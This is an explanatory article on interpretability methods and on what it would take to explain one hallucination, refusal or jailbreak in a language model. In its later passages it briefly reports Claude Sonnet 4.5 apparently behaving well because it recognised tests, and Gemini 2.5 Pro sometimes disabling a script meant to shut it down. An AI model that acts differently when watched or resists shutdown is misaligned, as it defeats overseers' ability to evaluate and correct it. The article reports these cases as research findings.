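# Can interpretability explain a particular hallucination, refusal or jailbreak?

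## The three behaviours and the tools used to explain them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained models to learn how they produce their outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on large amounts of text instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns are opaque even to the company that built it. Researchers have used interpretability tools to study three behaviours that cause trouble for users and developers: hallucinations, refusals and jailbreaks.

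A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the real date is in autumn.

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request, either because it treats the request as harmful or because it lacks the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

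A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, if the maker of a quiz app trains its model never to give away the answers, a player's prompt that gets the model to reveal one is a jailbreak. Developers worry about jailbreaks that get models to answer dangerous requests.

Developers can measure how often each of the three behaviours occurs, and these rates are enough to compare two models. They are little help to a user who has received one wrong date and wonders whether to trust the rest of the reply. A developer who wants to repair a fault needs to know where in the model it is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint overview from five organisations, give this kind of "debugging" as one reason to study a model's internals. An investigator looking into a harmful answer needs to know whether a slightly different prompt would also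 have produced it.

Identical outputs can also have different causes. In Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that answers "Austin" may have seen that exact question in training. Or it may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, in which case it can probably handle other cities as well. The answer alone does not show which happened. Researchers have analysed this small, harmless example with several of the tools described below.

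### Three answers to "why did it say that?"

One kind of answer describes how training produced the tendency. For hallucination, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it classifies them badly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after the first stage of training. Later training could in principle teach it to reply "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other general accounts: human raters, whose preferences shape the later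 training, favour answers that agree with them, and Xu and colleagues have offered a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. These accounts apply equally to 15 June and 1 January, so they don't explain why the model produced one date and not the other, or why it guessed at all on that occasion.

Another kind of explanation identifies the part of the prompt that caused the output. Anyone can look for it by editing the prompt. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", so the city's name matters. The edit doesn't show whether the model looked the answer up in one step or worked it out in two.

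The remaining answer traces the internal steps that led from this prompt to this output. Batson compares it to explaining a tennis player's missed shot. A commentator may blame distraction, while a physical account would follow the feet, the knee and the swing. He also describes a case which suggests that asking the model won't provide this kind of explanation. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers found that it had used parallel paths, some estimating the sum and another working out its last digit.

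*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining why a model made one particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems. The first kind of explanation is local and the second is global. The paper uses the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the global project, so explaining one hallucination often means using tools for a narrower purpose than researchers had in mind.

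### From tokens to probabilities

Understanding most of these tools requires knowing the design of the transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models use. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

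Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the vector at "is" can include information from the vector at "Dallas". The MLP then processes each position separately. It is made of many units called neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number that depends on the total. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position, so that vector is a running total carried from layer to layer.

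After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with made-up logits of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "Sacramento", the probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model then outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a reply of twenty tokens takes twenty runs. An "explanation of an output" is usually an explanation of one token.

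The numbers that the model computes on the way to its output are its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern $d$ across those numbers. To measure how strongly it is present in an activation vector $x$, researchers take the dot product $x \cdot d$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are hard to interpret. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. A feature is a direction or unit, found by a tool, that tends to be active when a recognisable concept, such as Texas, is present.

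### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without naming them in advance. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training penalises both the gap between the sum and the original and the use of too many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any given token. Researchers then read texts on which a given feature is active and write a label for it, such as "Texas" if the texts all concern Texas. The label is based only on a correlation, so it does not show whether the model used the feature to arrive at "Austin".

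Sparse autoencoders also make it hard to trace how one feature influences the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature typically combines many nonlinear neurons, so the traced path either becomes unmanageably large or mixes up what holds for one prompt with what holds in general. They instead use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input through a wide layer of rarely active features. This replaces the MLP's hard-to-read computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes a state. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also let each feature write to all later layers. They trained such a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

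They use this to build an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt and one output token that shows which features influenced which others and the output. They run the model on the prompt, record which features are active and keep the attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's strength times a connection weight, and these products become the arrows of the graph. The transcoder never reproduces the MLPs exactly, so an error node holds the difference at each point. With these nodes included, the totals match the original model's output on that prompt. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and they can't be interpreted. Pruning then removes the weakest nodes and arrows, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold.

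Lindsey and colleagues drew this graph for the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features. The word "capital" feeds a group of features that promotes naming some capital, and this group and "Texas" both feed a group that promotes the token "Austin". The graph also has arrows straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The joint overview reports both the two-step route and this shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

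The arrows are causal within the transcoder's version of the model, but Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. They found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but leaves room for wrong arrows. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one way the arrows could be wrong. In a toy system whose true workings were known, the training penalty pushed cross-layer transcoders to rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. If the same thing happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less trustworthy than the route through Texas.

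The method behind these graphs takes attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. A group called OpenMOSS has made a version of the Dallas graph that adds interpretable attention, now hosted on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, although an output may occur because a feature stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

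### Changing the model's internals

Researchers test whether a component matters in the model itself by changing it and watching the output. Ablation removes or blanks a component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists several replacements for the missing activation: zeros, an average over other prompts, the value from one other prompt, or the value from a noisy version of the same prompt. The choice matters because the model may never encounter a vector of zeros in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues went further and pushed feature groups to negative values. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, the capital-naming group barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model output words that were not capitals. These results are causal evidence, and they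 match the graph.

Activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then reruns it on one of them with a chosen activation copied from the other. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". When they copy the activation at "Tower" from a middle layer into the Colosseum run, the model answers "Paris" instead.

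*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what one learns. If copying a Dallas activation into the Oakland run produces "Austin", that activation was sufficient to produce the answer there. If copying an Oakland activation into the Dallas run removes "Austin", the Dallas activation it replaced was necessary. A common score sets the unpatched run at 0 and the run that supplied the activation at 1. For example, if the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento" is −4 in the Oakland run, +4 in the Dallas run and +2 in the patched Oakland run, the patch has raised the difference by six of the eight units between the two runs, for a score of 0.75.

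A patch does cause the change that follows it, but inferring a mechanism from that change takes more care, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the case when it credits patching with "definitive causal claims". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied value may not fit its new surroundings, and that several circuits may do the same job. The second problem could arise with the Dallas prompt. If the shortcut alone can produce "Austin", blocking the Texas step may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the step played no part.

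Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs, so that the activation becomes $x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey and colleagues turned down the "Texas" features and turned up the "California" features that they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model then output "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. (The terms are used loosely, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some authors would call this kind of intervention patching.) The result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the answer to the Dallas question, since a memorised answer should not change with the state features. It does not show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. For some replacements that were not US states, the researchers had to steer more strongly before the answer changed, and stronger steering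 makes the experiment less like the run it is meant to explain.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for Texas, they would run the model on many prompts, some about Texan cities and some about other cities, record the activations at one layer, and fit weights that separate the two sets. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which finds concepts that researchers did not specify, a probe tests for one they chose beforehand.

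A probe that sorts the prompts perfectly shows that information about Texas is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore class what probes detect as correlations. However, the weights of a simple probe form a direction, which a researcher can subtract during the Dallas run to see whether the answer "Austin" changes. If it does, that is evidence of causation, with the same cautions as for any other steering experiment. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the information the probe detected, or it may have reached "Austin" by the shortcut, which a probe trained on Texas isn't designed to detect.

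## What an explanation of one output must do

Someone who asks why a model answered "Austin" may want to know why it didn't answer "Sacramento", or why it didn't answer "Houston". In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on the Dallas prompt, these two questions have different answers. The "Dallas" features help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't answer "Sacramento", because without them it named other state capitals. The capital-naming features help explain why it didn't answer "Houston", because without them it stopped naming capitals. Philosophers call such questions contrastive because they ask why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. A good answer cites something that made the difference between the two.

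For a hallucination, the usual contrast is between answering and replying "I don't know". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes work on this by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to track whether a model could recall any facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features made models invent answers where they would otherwise have replied "I don't know", and made them reply "I don't know" to easy questions. A similar finding in DeepSeek-V3 could explain why it gave Kalai a birthday at all, but not why the date it gave was 15 June.

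The contrast between 15 June and 3 July may have no explanation inside the network. The network only gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate step then picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. If Kalai's three prompts were identical, the network started each reply from the same probabilities, and the random draw led to different dates. Interpretability could explain why many dates had a substantial probability, but not why the draw picked a particular one.

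A refusal calls for a different contrast, between the refused request and a similar one that the model answers. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program, but explains how to "stop" one. A violence feature active only on the first request might account for the difference, but a programming feature equally active on both can't, even if it influences both replies.

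An explanation of a jailbreak must show why the model answered the reworded request but refused the plain one. If a player's rewording gets an answer out of the quiz app, the model may have failed to recognize what the player was asking for, or it may have recognized the request and answered anyway. The two failures need different fixes, so the explanation must identify which one occurred, not only which words made the difference.

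Activation patching involves a contrast, because the researcher must choose a second prompt. Patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts helps explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but it is much less useful for explaining why the model didn't answer "Houston", since both prompts ask for a capital.

### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the conditions that held at the time. For example, the bursting of a water pipe follows from the law that water expands as it freezes and the facts that the pipe was full and the night was cold. Anyone who had known the relevant laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted the event.

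Anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, can make such a derivation. The weights and the prompt are the conditions, the network's arithmetic supplies the laws, and running the model derives the probabilities. But this doesn't help anyone understand why the model answered "Austin". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the strange paradox of the field that researchers know everything about the network at the level of arithmetic and still don't understand it. They think a good explanation also compresses, giving a shorter description from which a person can reproduce or predict what the model does.

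Another well-known problem with Hempel's account is that it lets effects explain their causes. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. James Woodward's 2003 account avoids this by tying explanation to intervention. An explanation must identify factors that would change the outcome if we changed them, so we can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Shortening the pole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow by changing the angle of the light wouldn't change the pole's height. Similarly, a probe may detect a representation of Texas in a model's activations that doesn't help cause the output, and we would need to intervene on that representation to find out.

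Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, wants an explanation to describe the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. A steering experiment can meet Woodward's standard but fall short of Craver's, because it may show that a direction matters without showing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it. However, Craver doesn't require explanations to go down to the smallest parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites him for the point that mechanisms span several levels of organisation, and adds that no level is more truly mechanistic than the others. On this view, an explanation of "Austin" in terms of features is not defective just because it leaves out individual neurons.

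### Two accounts designed for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put four conditions on an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network itself, not the product built around it | Explaining an answer by the reasoning text that a chatbot wrote first |
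| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | A handy rule of thumb that matches nothing inside the network |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output | "Austin" often appears near "Texas" in the training data |
| Falsifiable | An experiment could prove it wrong | A story that would fit any answer the model gave |

The causal-mechanistic condition rules out explanations by purpose, such as "the model refused in order to keep users safe". It also rules out explanations by general law, such as Kalai and colleagues' theory of why training produces hallucinations, though that theory may be useful in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, which would exclude every attribution graph that has error nodes if applied strictly.

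They acknowledge that the model-level condition has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems rather than bare networks. If a separate filter blocked a user's request, studying the network would not explain the refusal.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithful explanation. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches the steps in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds numbers by the schoolbook method, an explanation that could meet the first standard but fails the second.

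Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from Woodward's view and make it precise. They ask when a network can count as carrying out a simpler algorithm. Their answer requires a translation between the two under which interventions have matching effects:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ turns $i$ into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as translating the change first and then running the algorithm with it.

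For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm might look up the city's state and then that state's capital. Setting its "state" variable to California makes it return "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues made the corresponding change to Claude 3.5 Haiku's features and also got "Sacramento". This is one match, but the definition requires one for every intervention that the translation covers.

Under this account, a probe result would not count as an explanation without an intervention to support it. Nor would an algorithm that gives the right answers through intermediate steps that correspond to nothing in the network. The account allows more omissions than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition does. In one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples, a whole layer of the network has no counterpart in the algorithm.

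However, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under some mild assumptions, a large enough network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task if researchers may use any translation at all. These translations are so contrived that Sutter and colleagues had trouble finding them in practice. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much, because an explanation should also help us predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables inside models using only simple linear translations and found that these variables helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as a price given in another currency.

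Geiger and colleagues also concede that for explaining only one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it would be hard to ask for more than matching interventions. Someone who studies one reply in isolation may therefore find several algorithms that fit it equally well, and would have to look at other prompts to choose between them.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possibility.

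They first searched for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections, that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

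Larger networks had more rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four functions. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, have fewer rival explanations.

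Part of the result comes from a weak test. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself isn't necessarily the one the full network uses, so some of the 85 circuits may be idle during a normal run. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which an explanation must also give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. But the 159 placements had already passed an intervention test, so adding interventions doesn't automatically solve the problem. Choosing the simplest candidate doesn't either because, as they point out, one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

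One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If two explanations each predict the model's behaviour and allow researchers to control it, a developer can use either. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to fix the model, but less so for an investigator who has to report what actually happened.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* offers a different reply, explanatory pluralism. Biologists describe the same organism at several levels for different purposes, and the descriptions don't conflict. Pluralism can likewise reconcile an explanation in terms of features with one in terms of neurons. It doesn't resolve the conflict between explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. Their explanations make incompatible claims about the same neurons.

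Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network does have a unique ideal explanation, given by the structures it has learned. If they are right, the tests are flawed because they fail to single it out, but a researcher who has only those tests still cannot tell which explanation it is.

Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to language models, and the evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. Small variations in the input led the search method to different circuits, but the circuits were interchangeable in function, so it mattered little which one a researcher reported. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own alternative circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not, so two competent analysts could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

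*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied models from three families answering ordinary questions and tested every subset of the group of neurons that an explanation would name. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A model that makes up a birthday is probably unsure, so a hallucination may be harder to trace to one mechanism than a correct answer. The study also found that ablating the same neurons with zeros and with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results.

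### How complete must an explanation be?

Researchers disagree about how much of the mechanism they need to know. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of understanding networks fully. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives only a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

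Gao requires a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. One way to test this is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference, then check whether the model still performs as before. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised.

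Gao still sees progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models with few connections. Gao expects the methods can extend to existing models, but for now these results don't explain anything that Claude or ChatGPT has output.

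A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is out of reach even for one question. To be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to check the whole model to show that nothing elsewhere undermines it. The commenter considers strong but imperfect evidence a more realistic goal, but doubts that it still counts as "ambitious". Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, makes even this weaker goal difficult.

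In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team found progress disappointing, and the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are practical problems with a measurable result that stand in for a larger goal.

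In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that something related to the recognition affected the model's behaviour, although the researchers understood little about how it recognised tests. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't bring back the misbehaviour. "It behaved well because it knew it was a test" is therefore a looser explanation than the headline result suggests.

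Google DeepMind also recommends trying simple methods first. Its researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. This explanation addresses a clear contrast and made a successful prediction without anyone examining activations. Any explanation based on internals should be compared with the results of such simple methods.

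Gao agrees with Nanda's team that experiments should decide whether an explanation is right, but they differ over how much a researcher can safely leave unexplained. Nanda's team accepts leaving much unexplained if the explanation passes a useful test. Gao worries that the unexplained part contains whatever will make the explanation fail the next test.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott doubt that a short, faithful explanation exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As an example, they cite a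 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. Those components accounted for less of the performance when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size is strongest against global explanations. A local explanation of "Austin" doesn't have to compress terabytes of weights, since most of what the model has learned plays no part in that answer. But the argument becomes strong again when we ask whether the explanation holds for the next prompt. A jailbreak is by definition an exception to the model's usual refusals, so an explanation of refusals that covers only typical requests will miss exactly the prompts that developers worry about. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons than individual circuits, and the directions that researchers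 use for steering are such patterns.

### Five tests for a single explanation

The five tests below require more than a useful result, because otherwise a lucky fix would count as an explanation. They require less than a complete mechanism, because every explanation of a large model's output would fail that standard today, and we could not tell the better ones from the worse. An explanation can pass some of the tests and fail others.

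1. **Does it answer the contrast?** An explanation of a false birthday should make clear whether it explains why the model answered at all or why it chose that date.

2. **Does an intervention on the real model confirm it?** Changing a feature only in a transcoder's version of the model isn't enough. The result is also more convincing if it survives a change in the type of ablation.

3. **How much does it leave out?** Error nodes, fixed attention patterns and parallel routes are all omissions. Researchers can often estimate their size by measuring how much of the behaviour the named components reproduce.

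4. **Does it predict what the model will do with new inputs?** The researcher should make the forecast before running the model, and should include prompts where the explanation implies that the behaviour will disappear. Rival mechanisms that agree about the original prompt may disagree about these.

5. **Does it beat a guess made without internals?** Someone who has only read the prompt and the reply, and perhaps tried a few rewordings, can often predict what the model will do next. If that person does as well as the researcher with the attribution graph, the graph may still show a developer where to make a repair, but it hasn't improved the prediction.

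## Explaining a share of behaviour and predicting behaviour

Researchers often report that an explanation accounts for some percentage of what a model does. This may be a percentage of the variation in the model's activations, of its skill at predicting text, or of its score on one narrow task. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, and even one that does well on all three can be wrong about the particular output that a user or investigator cares about.

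### Three measures of the share explained

Variance explained measures how closely a sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activations. If $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's copy of it, $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many tokens, then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

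The share of variance explained is 1 for an autoencoder that copies its input perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than always outputting the average vector. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance, so the autoencoders explained 85% to 99% of it.

This measure gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what later layers use. Suppose an activation contains a topic signal that is +10 or −10 and a refusal signal that is +1 or −1, each value equally often. Their variances are 100 and 1. An autoencoder that copied the topic signal perfectly and lost the refusal signal would explain 99% of the variance but be useless for explaining refusals.

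Loss recovered accounts for the effect on the model's output. Researchers replace the real activations with the autoencoder's copy, let the model continue running, and measure its loss. A lower loss is better. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next in a text.

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\hat{x}}}{L_0 - L_M}$$

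Here $L_M$ is the model's normal loss, $L_0$ is its loss when researchers ablate the activations, and $L_{\hat{x}}$ is its loss with the copy. If these losses were 2, 12 and 2.5, the autoencoder would recover 9.5 of the 10 units of loss that ablation adds, or 95%. This figure makes the copy look better than it is, because ablation does so much damage that almost any copy scores well by comparison. The remaining 0.5 of extra loss still cuts the probability of the correct token by about 39% on a typical token. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study that ran GPT-4 on the copies made by an autoencoder with 16 million features, which raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

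An explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss and still do worse than blind guessing. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions almost perfectly, with a loss near 0, and scrambling its activations makes it confidently wrong, with a loss of 5. An explanation that brings the loss down to 1 has recovered 80% of the difference. But giving each answer a probability of 50%, whatever the question, would result in a loss of only 0.69.

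The measure closest to explaining a particular behaviour is the recovered fraction. Marks and colleagues define it for a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a score for the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts. The full model's score is $m(M)$. To get $m(C)$, researchers leave the circuit alone and replace everything outside it with average activations. To get $m(\emptyset)$, they replace everything. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit recovers 2.4 of 3 units, or 80%.

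Marks and colleagues tested whether a 70-million-parameter model chose a verb that agreed with its subject. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the score. But for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they kept 86 nodes so that they could label the circuit by hand, and those nodes recovered only 21% of the score. Their circuits may also include error nodes, which explain nothing about the behaviour. Removing these nodes from the running total that passes between layers severely reduced the model's performance, so part of the "explained" share can come from them.

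The choice of components matters too. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) recovered nearly all of it on the same kind of test with about 200, although in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They counted the units inside each MLP instead of the MLP's outputs, and ranked them with a better method.

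### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually call a circuit's recovered fraction its faithfulness. A perfectly faithful circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, but the full model may not depend on it. For example, if the Texas route and the shortcut could each produce "Austin" alone, a circuit containing only the Texas route would be perfectly faithful, but the model could still produce "Austin" without it.

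Completeness tests for this by reversing the ablation. Researchers ablate the circuit and keep its complement $\bar{C}$, which is everything else:

$$\frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The best score is 0, because then nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. The Texas route in the example scores 1, the worst result. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reverses the scale and calls the measure "kill", where 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidate components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may be equally faithful, but a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique.

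Minimality means that a circuit contains only the parts the behaviour needs. Without this requirement, the whole model would be the best circuit for every behaviour, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. Researchers test for minimality by ablating parts of the circuit and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. But smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which limits how much researchers can remove.

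Even if a model needs a circuit for a task, the circuit may reveal little about that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. With one search method, the difference in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. The models may need these components for nearly everything they do.

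Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. A neuron-level explanation of one output could therefore be accurate and still describe little of how the model handles the next prompt.

Researchers usually average faithfulness and completeness over many prompts, but they can compute both for a single prompt. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for a model built as a testbed for interpretability. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Faithfulness is the probability that the circuit alone gives to "eat", divided by 0.98. On 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median size of 12, reached a faithfulness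 of at least 0.95. Nobody has shown that such small circuits exist for a refusal or a false birthday in ordinary chatbots.

### Why the score depends on the ablation

One much-studied circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

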